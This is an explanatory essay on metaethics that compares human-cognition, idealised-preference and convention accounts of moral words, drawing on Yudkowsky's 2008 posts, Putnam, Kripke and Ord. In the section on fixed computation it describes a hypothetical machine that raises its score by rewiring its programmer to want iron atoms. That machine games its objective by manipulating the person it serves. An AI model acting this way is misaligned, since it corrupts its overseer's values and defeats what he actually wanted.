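# What Moral Words Refer To: Human Cognition, Idealised Preferences or Social Convention

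## What the question asks and how an answer is tested

Metaethics is the study of what moral statements mean and what, if anything, makes them true. In ordinary moral argument, people debate whether a war is just or whether they may eat meat. Metaethicists ask what those people are talking about when they use words such as "right" and "wrong". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* opens with a list of the field's questions, including whether moral standards vary with culture, where moral facts come from if there are any, and how they relate to psychology and human conventions.

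Nearly everyone now accepts the sentence "Slavery is wrong", though for long stretches of history many people did not. Accepting it seems to mean thinking it is true. Crop prices and the cost of hired labour make "Slavery is profitable" true or false, but it is much less obvious what could make "Slavery is wrong" true or false.

The human-cognition account holds that moral words refer to a standard embodied in how people judge situations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Meaning of Right* (2008), describes this standard as a very long list of questions, including whether everyone survived, whether people are happy and whether they control their own lives. On this account, "Slavery is wrong" is true because slavery does badly by that standard, and it would stay true even if a pill made everyone approve of slavery.

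On the idealised-preference account, moral words refer to what people would want under better conditions, for instance if they knew the relevant facts and had thought for longer. "Slavery is wrong" is true if people in those conditions would want there to be no slavery, whatever slaveholders actually wanted. Defenders of the account have to specify whose wants count and what makes the conditions better.

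On the convention account, moral words refer to the rules a society has settled on. These rules are conventions because people follow them because others do, and a different set could have worked instead. The sentence "Slavery is wrong" is therefore true when said in a society whose rules forbid slavery, and false when said in one whose rules allow it.

These accounts partly overlap. Yudkowsky's standard includes the arguments that would sway a person who heard them, which brings his account close to idealised preferences. Seeing where the accounts differ requires a few distinctions from the philosophy of language.

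### Meaning, reference and what fixes it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines reference as a relation between a representation, such as a name, and an object. To see how reference differs from meaning, suppose someone in a waiting room mentions "the tallest person here". Anyone who knows English understands the phrase, but they have to look at the people in the room to find out that it refers to Anna, because its reference depends on their heights as well as on its meaning. If a taller basketball player walks in, the phrase will refer to the player instead, though its meaning hasn't changed.

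"I" has a simpler rule, which is that it stands for whoever is speaking. When Mary and John both say "I am hungry", their words have the same linguistic meaning, but Mary says that Mary is hungry and John says that John is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* sets out the philosopher David Kaplan's terms for this. The rule, which stays the same, is the word's "character", and what the word contributes on a given occasion, here Mary or John, is its "content".

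"Water" is a harder case, and the one that has mattered most to metaethics. In *Meaning and Reference*, Hilary Putnam (1973) imagines Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is a different compound, which he labels XYZ. People there call it "water", and at ordinary temperatures nobody could tell it from ours. Putnam then moves the story back to 1750, before chemists on either planet knew what their liquid was made of. An English speaker on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have had exactly the same thoughts and feelings about "water", yet Putnam argues that the first man's word referred to H2O and the second man's to XYZ. He concludes that a speaker's mental state is not enough to fix what the word refers to. The reference depends on the liquid around the speaker and on what counts as the same liquid, which scientists might need decades to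 investigate.

Putnam also gives an everyday example. He says that he cannot tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two trees are the same. His word "elm" still refers to elms, because other people in his linguistic community can tell the trees apart and he relies on them. A person can therefore use a word competently without being able to state what it applies to. Yudkowsky similarly claims that nobody can write down the standard they use to judge what is "right". The parallel is limited, however, because there is no group to whom everyone would defer about slavery in the way that jewellers with a doubtful ring can defer to someone who tests gold.

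The last distinction comes from Saul Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity*. Speakers often associate a name with a description. The description might give the meaning of the name, so that the two are synonyms, or it might only determine whom the name refers to. The University of Washington's notes on the book, *Kripke*, call this second role "something weaker than meaning" and illustrate the difference with Aristotle. Suppose that "Aristotle" meant "Plato's most famous student". Then "Plato taught Aristotle" would mean "Plato taught Plato's most famous student", which could not have been false. But Aristotle might never have met Plato. If the description only fixes the reference, this problem doesn't arise, because we can use the description to pick out the man and still say that he might have lived differently.

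Each of the three accounts of "wrong" has a stronger and a weaker form. A defender of the convention account may claim that "wrong" means "against our society's rules", or only that a society's rules determine what "wrong" refers to, without being any part of what speakers mean by it. An objection can refute the first claim without affecting the second, and much of the argument about all three accounts is misdirected because people do not notice which one they are attacking.

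### Indexicals and rigid designators

An indexical is an expression whose reference can shift with the context in which it is used. The standard examples are "I", "here", "today" and "you", whose reference depends on who is speaking, where, when and to whom.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* defines a rigid designator as a term that designates the same object in every possible world in which that object exists, and never designates anything else. A "possible world" is a complete way that things could have been. "Hesperus", an old name for the planet Venus seen in the evening, is rigid. The description "the brightest non-lunar object in the evening sky" also picks out Venus, but it isn't rigid. If cosmic dust had dimmed Venus, the description might have picked out Mars, while "Hesperus" would still have designated Venus.

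The definition concerns our own use of the word. We describe possible situations in our language, regardless of what the people in them call things. Suppose that in some alternative history everyone uses the sound "wrong" for whatever is good for trade. That alone does not affect whether slavery in that history is wrong in our sense.

It is tempting to treat "indexical" and "rigid" as opposites. They answer separate questions, and all four combinations occur.

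| Expression | Does its reference depend on who says it, when or where? | Does it, as used on one occasion, pick out the same thing in every possible situation? |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | Yes | Yes |
| "the tallest person here" | Yes | No |
| "Hesperus" | No | Yes |
| "the person who invented bifocals" | No | No |

When Mary says "I might have become a mathematician", "I" refers to Mary in every situation she considers, although it refers to John when John says it. "Water" is also both rigid and dependent on context, though less obviously. Putnam counts it as rigid, so given how we use the word, XYZ would not be water even in a world where it filled the lakes. He also thinks the word has what the Sacramento State outline *Indexicality and Rigidity* calls "an unnoticed indexical component", since water is whatever is suitably similar to the stuff around here. Philosophers have proposed context-sensitive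 treatments of "ought" and "should" as well. So even if one speaker's "wrong" would still apply to slavery in a world where he had come to like it, another speaker's "wrong" may still refer to something else.

### Where moral words came from, what they refer to, and why anyone should care

People who argue about the basis of morality often mix up three questions: what caused humans to have moral words and feelings, what those words refer to, and why anybody should care about what they refer to. For example, someone might argue that morality evolved because it helped groups cooperate, so "right" refers to what helps groups cooperate, so you ought to cooperate. The first claim could be true even if the other two are false.

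With other words, the reasons people have a word can easily differ from what it refers to. Thirst may be part of the reason people needed a word for water, but the word does not refer to thirst. Still, the history of a word can be evidence about its reference. On Putnam's view, what "water" refers to depends heavily on which liquid people were dealing with when they learned to say it. Someone who thinks moral words work similarly will want to know what people were responding to when they learned to say "wrong", and evolutionary or historical research could help to find out. Showing what the word refers to would then take a further argument.

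The cause of a moral intuition is also distinct from its justification. Yudkowsky believes that natural selection produced the human sense of right and wrong, but in the same essay he denies any general principle that people should do what they evolved to do, or even that they should trust their moral intuitions. A person can examine an intuition, find that other considerations count against it, and reject it.

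Why anyone should care about morality is also a separate question from what moral words refer to. Yudkowsky imagines a great light in the sky that announces that happiness is bad and pain is better. Anyone who heard it would still have to decide whether to obey. He directs the example at people who hope for a source of morality outside humanity, but the same doubt arises if morality is based on social convention or idealised preferences. A slaveholder could agree that slavery breaks the rules of his society, or that he would oppose it if he were better informed, and still ask why he should care.

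### Rival answers

The three accounts compete with older and better-known positions, including moral realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) describes moral realism as the view that there are moral truths which do not depend on human practices or thinking. For a realist, slavery would be wrong no matter how human minds worked or what any society had agreed. The realist Richard Boyd insists that everyone who uses "good" in moral contexts is talking about "a single objective property". Some philosophers use "realism" more loosely, for any view on which some moral sentences are literally true, which would include all three accounts. The narrower sense is more useful here because it distinguishes realism from the three accounts, each of which makes moral truth depend in some way on people.

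Expressivism is the view that someone who says "Slavery is wrong" expresses an attitude, such as disapproval of slavery, and does not describe anything. If that is correct, "wrong" does not refer to anything. Error theory is the view that moral sentences are attempts to state facts, but there are no moral facts, so "Slavery is wrong" is not true. John Mackie, its best-known defender, argued for it partly from the variation in moral codes between societies and periods. An error theorist may hate slavery as much as anyone, and his theory does not justify it, since he also denies that slaveholders have a moral right to their slaves.

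Moral relativism is the view that moral statements are true or false only relative to a person's or a group's standard. Some versions of the three accounts are forms of relativism. The convention account is relativist if each speaker's words refer to the rules of his own society. The idealised-preference account is relativist if each speaker's words refer to his own idealised wants and those wants differ between speakers.

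### The four tests

Philosophers choose between accounts by comparing them with how people talk and argue about morality. A poor fit does not refute an account outright, since ordinary speakers may be confused, as error theorists think they are. But anyone whose account clashes with common practice must explain how so many people came to misunderstand their own words. Theorists also agree enough about the practice to make the comparison fair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those who define moral disagreement differently still largely agree on which cases are clear examples of it.

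One test of an answer is whether it allows for moral disagreement. When an abolitionist says that slavery is wrong and a slaveholder says that it is not, they seem to contradict each other. Crude subjectivism has trouble explaining this, because it takes "Slavery is wrong" to report the speaker's own disapproval. The abolitionist then reports that she disapproves, the slaveholder reports that he does not, and both reports are true. G. E. Moore made this objection in 1912. It also threatens the convention account when the speakers come from societies with different rules. Some apparent conflicts pose no problem. If people in one society call polygamy acceptable and people in another call it unacceptable, each group may be speaking only about its own society, and then both can be right. Other disputes are harder to explain away. To isolate them, philosophers invented Moral Twin Earth, a planet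 whose people use moral words as we do, but whose words are tied to a different property.

Can a person or a whole society be mistaken about what is wrong? Slavery is Yudkowsky's example here too. Our ancestors thought they should enslave defeated enemies, and many people would now say they were mistaken. Individual mistakes are fairly easy to allow for, because even if "wrong" refers to a society's rules, a member can forget or misapply a rule. It is much harder to allow for a mistake that everyone in a society shares.

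One test of an answer is whether it allows for moral progress. The abolition of slavery looks like an improvement, whereas the disappearance of powdered wigs was only a change. Drawing that distinction requires a standard for comparing earlier beliefs with later ones. The standard cannot simply be whatever people believe later, because then every change would count as progress, including a return to slavery.

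Another test is whether the account gives the meaning of "right" as well as its reference. Chemists discovered what "water" refers to, but people who had never heard of hydrogen already understood the word. An account of "right" could likewise identify what the word refers to without explaining its meaning. Moore's open question argument is that, whatever natural property someone offers as the meaning of "good", one can still sensibly ask whether things with that property are good. How much this damages an account depends on whether it was meant to give the meaning or only the reference. Suppose someone says "Our rules allow slavery, and slavery is wrong". If "wrong" means "against our rules", she has contradicted herself, but she plainly does not seem to have done so. A philosopher who claims only that the rules fix the reference can accept that her remark makes sense, but then has to argue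 that it is false.

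## Human cognition as the source: "right" as a fixed computation

Yudkowsky, an artificial intelligence researcher, set out his account in a series of blog posts in the summer of 2008. He says he needed one because he wanted to build a machine that does what is right, which is hard without knowing what "right" stands for. Most of the posts are about people, however, and a reader can assess them without holding any view about machines.

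### How a brain labels things right

In *The Meaning of Right* he first puts aside what rightness is and asks how a human brain comes to label some things as right. He accepts that this is a different question, which belongs to cognitive science and could be answered fully without making any moral judgement. But he expects the answer to help, since he thinks rightness seems mysterious partly because we know it only from the inside, as creatures whose brains do the labelling.

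To see what needs explaining, Yudkowsky looks at how people reason about what to do. A train is heading for a child on the tracks, and a switch would stop it. If flipping the switch is right, then so is pulling a string tied to it, and so is pressing a button that tugs the string. Other things being equal, if an outcome is right, so is whatever would bring it about. Yudkowsky says it never occurred to him to doubt this, though he spent years doubting nearly everything else about morality. We can imagine someone who thinks human life has no value much more easily than someone who agrees that we should save the child but sees nothing in favour of pressing the button.

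People use these chains when they argue. If someone asks why we should press the button, we mention the string, then the switch, then the child. A mugger can likewise argue that you should give him your wallet because then he will have your money, which he should have. So it makes sense to keep asking why. But if we ask why the child should live, and someone answers that she may become a great scientist, we can ask what is good about that. A general rule such as "it is better for any child to live than to die" only postpones the problem, since the rule must also come from somewhere. If things become right only by leading to other right things, it is unclear how anything came to be right.

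Yudkowsky's answer is a simple planning machine that somebody has built to save children's lives. It works in these steps:

1. It searches forwards from the actions open to it and marks every situation it could reach.
2. It searches backwards from situations in which the child lives and marks those "leads-to-child-living". If situation X leads to situation Y, and Y has the mark, X gets the mark too.
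3. Where the two sets of marks meet, there is a sequence of actions that begins with something the machine can do and ends with a living child. The machine carries it out.

The backward marks need a starting point, and the builder made the machine start from the child's survival. Yudkowsky thinks that human "should" is the same kind of label, and that the sense that an act ought to be done is how this labelling feels to the creature doing it. Humans start from many more things than the machine. They can also generalise about the label, as hunters do when they were glad to have a waterskin on three hunts and conclude that taking one is a good idea.

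A claim about the machine's label can be true or false. Suppose it is an ordinary fact about the world that jumping in the air would save the child. It follows logically that tracing back from the child's survival attaches the label to jumping. This stays true even if the machine never jumps and instead stamps its left foot, which would work equally well.

### A computed property

Someone might object that the label "right" exists only in the brain, and that people who call an act "right" are mistaking a feature of their own minds for a feature of the act. Yudkowsky replies by imagining people whose brains automatically sort every group of objects by the remainder left when its size is divided by five. Seventeen leaves a remainder of 2, so a group of seventeen looks the same to them as a group of two. They have a word for each of the five looks, and they may not know how to count.

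They are mistaken if they think this look is a physical ingredient of the group, like an electric charge. But it is correct to apply the word for 2 to a group of seventeen and wrong to apply the word for 3, however sure the speaker feels. They can also discover, for instance, that any group that leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by ten leaves 2 when divided by five. Yudkowsky thinks rightness is similar, in that no instrument will ever detect it as a separate ingredient of an act, yet there are facts about which acts have it.

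The example shows that a property can depend on a computation and still be something people get wrong. It doesn't show that rightness is such a property. Nobody can write out the moral computation, though anyone can check a remainder, and Yudkowsky claims only that the moral computation is stable "more or less". It is also unclear whose computation it is. A second tribe might sort groups by their remainders after division by seven. Neither tribe would be mistaken about numbers, but if both used the same five sounds for their first five looks, they would misunderstand each other because the same sound would refer to different properties.

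### Functions of two inputs and of one

Yudkowsky had prepared an answer to that difficulty a month earlier, in *2-Place and 1-Place Words* (2008). Old science fiction magazines often had covers on which a bug-eyed monster carried off a woman. Fred, an imaginary cover artist, thinks this is natural because even an alien can see that she is prettier than its own kind. He wrongly assumes that attractiveness depends only on the woman, when it also depends on who is looking. In mathematical terms, he treats a function with two inputs, the admirer and the admired, as if it had only one.

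Another way to correct him is to say that attractiveness does take one input, but that Fred and the monster use different functions with the same name. Yudkowsky calls Fred's function Sexiness_20934 and the monster's Sexiness_72546. The woman scores 5 on Fred's and 0.01 on the monster's, and Fred and the monster could agree about both figures. Fred's function can be defined in terms of skin, clothing and so on, without mentioning Fred. He uses it to choose whom to flirt with, but that is a fact about Fred and not part of the function's definition.

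Programmers call the step from the first treatment to the second "currying", after the mathematician Haskell Curry. Addition takes two numbers. If we supply only the number 2, we get a function that adds 2 to any number, so it gives 5 for 3. Similarly, if we supply Fred to the two-input version of attractiveness, we get Fred's function, which takes only the person being assessed as its input.

Yudkowsky claims that "right" is a one-place word. Its only inputs are an act and its circumstances, which are judged by the long list of questions about survival, happiness and the rest. A two-place "right" would also take a person as an input and judge the act by what that person favours. Yudkowsky says that a pill that made him want to kill people would not make killing right, because what he wants is not an input to the one-place word.

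However, he calls the two treatments of "sexy" equally valid, so he needs another reason to prefer the one-place treatment of "right". He appeals to how people react to examples. Most of us do not believe that an act would become right if we came to want it. This is good evidence against a "right" that depends on the wants of whoever is acting, but it does not explain how two speakers with different one-place functions could be discussing the same thing.

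### A starting point in the speaker

In *Could Anything Be Right?* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that only a standard inside the speaker could give the word "right" its initial meaning. In 1999, he writes, he thought he knew nothing about morality, so that for all he knew it might require the extermination of the human species. He hoped to build a superintelligent machine that would find out what morality required.

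He later decided that this position made no sense. He would have had to write some program, and if he really knew nothing about morality, he had no reason to think that one program's output was more likely to be morality than another's. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Donald Davidson, someone who believes that beavers live in deserts, are pure white and weigh 300 pounds has no beliefs about beavers at all, not even false ones. Similarly, someone who claims to know nothing about right and wrong has to explain how asking about them differs from asking about a nonsense word.

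This leaves plenty of room for doubt. A scientist may change her view of what counts as evidence after reading a mathematical proof she did not know existed, because something in how she already thought made the proof convincing. Similarly, a person can be unsure what morality is and still be able to recognise it. Yudkowsky concludes that we have to start from the way we already respond to moral arguments, and that we can go on to criticise any part of it. He says that a mind's starting point identifies its "moral frame of reference".

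One commenter on the post objected that Yudkowsky had conflated two separate worries. The commenter granted that we may have to know something about morality for the word to have a meaning, but said it does not follow that the standard in our heads is any less arbitrary than a stone tablet that reads "Thou shalt murder", since we merely happen to find one in our DNA and the other on a rock. The commenter is right that these worries are separate. Yudkowsky's argument does explain why "right" would not refer to what is on the tablet: nobody who used the word was ever responding to the tablet. But the argument does not give anyone a reason to care more about the standard in their head than about the tablet.

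### Ord's summary and the two calculators

The philosopher Toby Ord asked whether Yudkowsky's *The Meaning of Right* could be fairly summarised as the claim that "I should X" means "I would attempt to X if I were fully informed". He had good grounds for this reading, because Yudkowsky had written that his own present values approximate the ones he would hold after hearing all the arguments. But Yudkowsky rejected the summary, and wrote *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008) to explain why.

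He asks us to imagine programmers who build a powerful machine to do what its programmer wants. They get the design nearly right, and the machine scores possible futures like this:

| | 20 units of X exist | 30 units of Y exist |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer weakly wants X | 20 | 0 |
| The programmer strongly wants Y | 0 | 60 |

The programmer begins by weakly wanting X, which is hard to get. Y, which might be iron atoms, is easy to make. The machine could supply X and score 20, but it will instead alter the programmer's brain so that he strongly wants iron, make a lot of it, and score 60.

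Yudkowsky thinks small repairs to the design will fail. If the programmers tell the machine to ignore how strongly people want things, it still gains by making the programmer want something it is certain it can provide. If they forbid it to change him at all, it cannot talk to him, because talking changes people. If they forbid particular methods, it will look for others. The underlying fault is that the design counts any future in which we get what we then want as a good one, and people do not judge futures that way. If we did, we would be happy for someone to make us want something easy to provide.

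A commenter replied that people do this to themselves. Some study ascetic philosophies to be content with less, and few would refuse a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. Another commenter answered that such people change what they pursue as a means but keep their terminal values, the things they value for their own sake. That is plausible for the pill, since people who take it still want to enjoy what they drink, but less clear for a serious ascetic, who may have come to value different things.

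Yudkowsky then compares two calculators. Someone presses "2", "+" and "3" on each.

- The first calculator computes the answer to "What is 2 + 3?"
- The second computes the answer to "What does this calculator output when you press 2, + and 3?"

The first calculator is correct only if it shows 5, so if a fault makes it show 6, it has made an error. The second is correct whatever it shows, because showing a number makes that number the right answer. The machine in the example resembles the second calculator, because it can make an outcome count as good by making the programmer want it. Yudkowsky says that people resemble the first. When we wonder what to do, we are not trying to predict our own decision, and if we were, any decision would be right.

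The first calculator may have no access to its own workings, in which case it cannot print out its question and pass it to a more powerful machine. Yudkowsky thinks people are in the same position. He replaces Ord's summary with the claim that "I should X" means that X answers a particular question, which begins "What will save my people? How can we all have more fun?" and continues through perhaps a thousand other items that the speaker may be unable to state.

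The machine that alters its programmer is a good argument against the view that whatever a person wants is right. It is a weaker argument against Ord, who had written "fully informed", because rewiring someone's brain does not inform him of anything. In the same discussion, a commenter pointed out that the machine could easily be repaired by defining the programmer's values by what was true of him before anyone switched it on. The machine could then gain nothing by changing him. The repair holds the machine's standard constant, as a fixed question does for "right". This suggests that the original design went wrong in when it consulted the programmer's wants, rather than in consulting them at all.

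### Q_P, its extrapolation, and Mary

Ord was partly glad that Yudkowsky had rejected the summary, because he thought the view it described was false. But he could not see where the fixed question was supposed to come from. In his notation, each person P has a question Q_P, and when P says "I should X", P means that X answers Q_P. He asked how Q_P is generated, and whether it is what P would want after hearing all the best empirical and moral arguments. He also asked whether, if P's preferences later change, P meant something different by "should" before the change or was mistaken either before or after it.

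Yudkowsky answered that "generated" could mean several things. Evolution and cultural history caused Q_P to exist, a well-designed machine could copy it by examining P's brain, and P can justify a belief about what is good only by appealing to it. He also distinguished Q_P from EV_Q_P. Q_P is a starting state that includes a specification of how it changes in response to arguments, and EV_Q_P is the extrapolated volition that someone constructs by working those changes through. A change in P's preferences that Q_P or EV_Q_P provides for is moral progress, and P stays within the same frame of reference. If a hostile machine reprograms P's brain, it has harmed P, and something other than "should" now directs what P does.

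Ord still could not tell which theory this was, so he posed a simple case. Mary values only her own pleasure. Certain arguments, if she heard them, would lead her to value the sum of everyone's pleasure, and no further argument would change her mind. Ord asked whether Q_Mary is "What maximises Mary's pleasure?" or "What maximises the sum of pleasure?" By his own summary, it would be the second, because that is what she would want if she knew all the relevant arguments. He also asked whether it would matter if Mary strongly opposed changing her values.

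Yudkowsky replied that Q_Mary includes both the question about her own pleasure and her responsiveness to the arguments that would change that question. EV_Q_Mary could well be "What maximises the sum of pleasure?" In his view, ordinary use of "should" takes account of how a person would respond to moral arguments, so Mary's "should" refers to EV_Q_Mary. Suppose Mary has a cake that would give more pleasure in total if she shared it. On this view, her statement "I should eat all of this myself" is false, even though it fits everything she currently values and she has never heard the arguments that would change her mind.

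He said that giving Mary a drug is not giving her an argument, and that she could reject the drug on moral grounds even though it would change what she wants. He admitted that some religious believers might insist that their values must never change. Even for them, he said, responding to factual arguments is always valid, which he called a moral judgement of his own.

Ord also raised the problem of whether two good changes can add up to a bad one. Suppose P's standard on Monday approves of Tuesday's, and Tuesday's approves of Wednesday's, but Monday's does not approve of Wednesday's. Yudkowsky answered that this is progress, and that the ancient Greeks might well be horrified by parts of our civilisation. But his answer weakens the sense in which the standard is fixed. If approval at each step is enough, the starting standard determines which steps are allowed, but they can lead to a standard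 it does not approve of.

Another commenter asked why Yudkowsky did not define the ideal as what someone would believe after hearing all the relevant arguments. He answered that "relevant" already separates influences we approve of from influences we don't, and that people might reach different conclusions if they heard the same arguments in a different order. So someone has to choose a method of extrapolation, and that choice is also open to moral criticism. We can't use EV_Q_P to choose the method, because we would first need to know what EV_Q_P is. Like the second calculator, a computation defined that way would either never finish or be able to produce any answer.

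### No argument for every mind

Yudkowsky gives up on finding a moral argument that would persuade every possible mind. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), he considers all the minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or fewer. There are roughly two to the power of a trillion of them, so a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false. Any argument, however convincing we find it, would probably fail to convince at least one of them.

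The number of possible minds does not by itself prove that no argument persuades them all. Every triangle has three sides, however many triangles there are, and being open to certain arguments may likewise be part of being a mind. So Yudkowsky also argues from physics. Suppose that a mind accepts an argument, and that this consists in a transistor putting out +3 volts at a certain moment. An engineer could build a nearly identical system with a device that makes the transistor put out −3 volts at that moment. The argument cannot prevent this, so whether it compels a mind depends on how the mind works.

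A believer in universal moral arguments will probably reply that a mind with such a device is broken, and that the claim covers only rational minds. But "rational" then has to refer to some feature of how a mind works, and minds without that feature are possible. Yudkowsky makes the same point about reasoning from evidence. If someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel, a standard rule gives a probability of 5/7 that the next ball will be red. A mind that began with different assumptions could follow the laws of probability just as strictly and arrive at 2/7. He says that removing all of a mind's assumptions to make it impartial would leave it no more able to reason than a rock.

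Yudkowsky's usual example of a mind that moral arguments cannot persuade is a machine that only wants there to be as many paperclips as possible. It might understand the case against slavery and be unmoved, but that would not make the case unsound. Yudkowsky denies that "the sky is blue" becomes a personal opinion just because some possible mind would never accept it, and he treats morality in the same way. A moral realist could agree, since there might be moral truths that some minds will never accept. Yudkowsky differs from the realist in saying that humanity is the only foundation morality has.

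Allan Crossman, commenting on *Morality as Fixed Computation*, thought that this made Yudkowsky a moral relativist. He wrote that it may be an objective matter whether an act is good by one person's standard, but there is no objective way to show that one standard is more correct than another, except by the standards themselves. Another commenter disagreed because he was willing to call a paperclip-maximising machine an abomination. That does not answer Crossman, who never denied that people can condemn the machine by their own standard. But they cannot show that their standard is better without using it, and Yudkowsky says openly that he has no way around this.

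### Whether this is still a rival to idealised preferences

After the exchange with Ord, the account looks like a form of idealised-preference view, at least in what it implies about the reference of "should". Yudkowsky rejected Ord's summary but then accepted the result it gives for Mary. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a later page on a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed, presents extrapolated volition as the theory people reach when they question what "right" means. The LessWrong wiki's page on metaethics places Yudkowsky closest to the philosopher Frank Jackson, whose view also involves idealisation, since he holds that moral words refer to whatever fits the role they would have in our moral beliefs once those beliefs had matured through debate.

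Yudkowsky might say that his account differs because it has a fixed starting point. If someone rewires Mary tonight to crave iron atoms, then tomorrow she would want iron if fully informed. On his account this doesn't matter, because Mary's "should" today starts from her standard today. But a defender of idealised preferences can also start from Mary as she is when she speaks, so a fixed starting point only distinguishes Yudkowsky's account from careless versions of that view.

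Yudkowsky and Ord disagree about who decides which changes of mind count. Ord wanted a description free of moral judgements, and by the "best" arguments he meant only the most convincing ones. Yudkowsky thinks there is no such description, and that the choice must come from the person's own standard. But when the believers' standard forbids any change, he overrules it with a moral judgement of his own. He also told Ord that EV_Q_P depends partly on how the person doing the extrapolating interprets it. If so, what the believer's "should" refers to depends partly on somebody else's standard.

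The clearest difference concerns meaning. In Ord's summary, "I should X" is a statement about what the speaker would do. In a later exchange with the philosopher Richard Chappell, collected in *All of RichardChappell's Comments + Replies*, Yudkowsky said that his moral statements are not about language use or about human brains and desires. When he says that we should save the child, he is talking about the child. But Kripke showed how a description can fix a name's reference without giving its meaning. Similarly, Mary's idealised preferences could make her "should" refer to the sum of pleasure, even though she means nothing about preferences when she says it. A defender of idealised preferences who claims only this much does not disagree with Yudkowsky.

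The calculators do not fit this version of the account very well. Two plus three is five whatever any calculator displays, but whether the sum of pleasure answers Mary's question depends on how she is built, since that determines which arguments would move her. If another woman with the same selfish values heard the same arguments and was unmoved, she would be speaking truly when she said that she should eat the whole cake. Unlike the second calculator, Mary can still be mistaken, since she may not know where the arguments would take her. But the arguments do not help her discover any fact separate from her responses. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has a similar worry about any inquiry whose endpoint is supposed to make itself correct. Such an inquiry could veer towards maximising bricks and thereby make bricks the right goal. Yudkowsky can reply that Mary's present standard would never approve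 a step in that direction. But after his answer to Ord about Monday and Wednesday, he cannot promise that a long series of approved steps would not get there.

Two days after the post on calculators, Yudkowsky wrote in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008) that the word "computation" had not conveyed his meaning as well as he had hoped. He still held that people can be wrong about their own morality, because nobody has direct access to what that morality would output.

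## Whether the word is indexical, rigid or both

Yudkowsky says that a pill that made him want to kill people would not make killing right. Most people would agree, but anyone who ties "right" to human cognition has to explain why it wouldn't. If human minds determine what the word refers to, we might expect changing those minds to change what is right. Whether this follows depends on how the word is connected to those minds, which we can understand in three ways.

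On a descriptive reading, "right" means roughly "what the people in the situation want", so it behaves like "popular". Whether a dish is popular in some situation depends on the tastes of the people there, no matter who is describing the situation.

On a single-standard reading, "right" rigidly refers to one standard, which human minds happen to embody. The word refers to that standard no matter who uses it or what situation they describe.

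On an indexical reading, "right" refers to the speaker's standard, much as "I" refers to the speaker. The word is also rigid on each occasion of use, so when Mary says that something would have been right in ancient Rome, she is judging it by her own standard, not the Romans'.

### The pill

Suppose we have never taken the pill, and another population took it long ago and has wanted to kill ever since. Members of both groups say "Killing is right", first about a situation in which nobody takes the pill and then about one in which everyone does.

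| Who is speaking | About a situation in which nobody takes the pill | About a situation in which everyone takes it |
|---|---|---|
| We are | Descriptive: false. Single-standard: false. Indexical: false. | Descriptive: true. Single-standard: false. Indexical: false. |
| People who took the pill are | Descriptive: false. Single-standard: false. Indexical: true. | Descriptive: true. Single-standard: false. Indexical: true. |

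When we say that the pill would not make killing right, we are speaking our own language about a situation in which people want something else. This is the case in the upper right cell, and only the descriptive reading gives the wrong answer there. The other two give the right answer because, on both, our word keeps its reference when we describe other situations. The pill is good evidence against the descriptive reading, but it does not help us choose between the other two, since they differ only about what the pill-takers say.

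Rigidity does not determine what the pill-takers' word refers to. If their word refers to the standard they now have, "Killing is right" is true in their language, and "Killing is wrong in their society" is true in ours. This may be uncomfortable, but the two claims are consistent, just as Putnam's Twin Earthers can truly call XYZ "water" while we truly deny that it is water.

Whether the pill-takers' word has changed its reference depends partly on how long people have been taking the pill. Someone who swallowed it ten minutes ago learned "right" from people who had not taken it, and she may still intend to use the word as they do. If so, she is mistaken, like a traveller who calls the liquid from the tap "water" on her first morning on Twin Earth. If everyone has taken the pill in infancy for ten generations, it is much harder to believe that the word still refers to a standard that nobody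 has.

Tom McCabe, commenting on *Morality as Fixed Computation*, imagined that someone had reprogrammed every human being, including murder victims, to like murder. Another commenter said he would want everybody changed back and would not take the moral arguments of murder-lovers seriously. McCabe asked whether a person born in 1800 and brought to the present would have refused to listen to arguments against slavery for similar reasons. Rigidity does not help answer this question. If a slaveholder's "right" rigidly named the standard he had in 1800, he could say truly, in his language, that we were wrong to free the slaves. Yudkowsky can call him mistaken only by claiming that the slaveholder's standard was already responsive to the arguments that later changed people's minds.

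### What fixes the reference

On Chappell's reading of Yudkowsky, a speaker's desires explain why "right" has its meaning but are not part of that meaning. The word means, roughly, "promotes X, Y and Z", where these are things outside the speaker's mind, such as other people's survival and happiness. It has this meaning because the speaker desires X, Y and Z, or would desire them after some idealisation. Chappell thinks that people who find Yudkowsky's account crudely subjective wrongly treat those desires as part of the meaning.

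He illustrates this with a version of himself, called KillerRichard, who has the desires of a serial killer. When KillerRichard says "Murder is right!", he speaks truly, because he is speaking a slightly different language. The real Chappell also speaks truly when he says that murder would still be wrong if he became that man. The table gives the same results for the indexical reading, but on that reading the two men would share a rule for the word, just as all English speakers share the rule that "I" refers to whoever is speaking. On Chappell's view, they share no such rule. They are like a British and an American speaker in 1950 who both used the word "billion", which then usually meant a million million in Britain and a thousand million in the United States.

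This interpretation helps Yudkowsky explain why a machine cannot make its actions right by changing its programmer to want iron atoms, since what the programmer would want afterwards does not affect what his word refers to now. It also needs no moral facts beyond the ordinary facts that science studies. Chappell rejects the account, partly because he thinks it leaves too little room for disagreement about fundamental values, and partly because it lets people know without investigation that their own fundamental values are right. He doubts that preferences should play any part in fixing what moral words refer to.

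A commenter answered that we know our own values imperfectly, so we can be mistaken about what is right. This allows Mary to be wrong about what her fundamental values are, but not about whether those values, whatever they are, are the right ones. Berit Brogaard, in *Moral Contextualism and Moral Relativism*, raises the same difficulty for any account on which the speaker's standards help to determine whether a moral sentence is true. On such an account, "My moral standards are correct" is as trivial as "If it is right to maximise utility, then it is right to maximise utility". Idealisation makes this less serious, because Mary's present standards may differ from those she would reach after hearing more arguments. But it is still trivial that the standards she would reach are correct, and a person can sensibly wonder whether they are.

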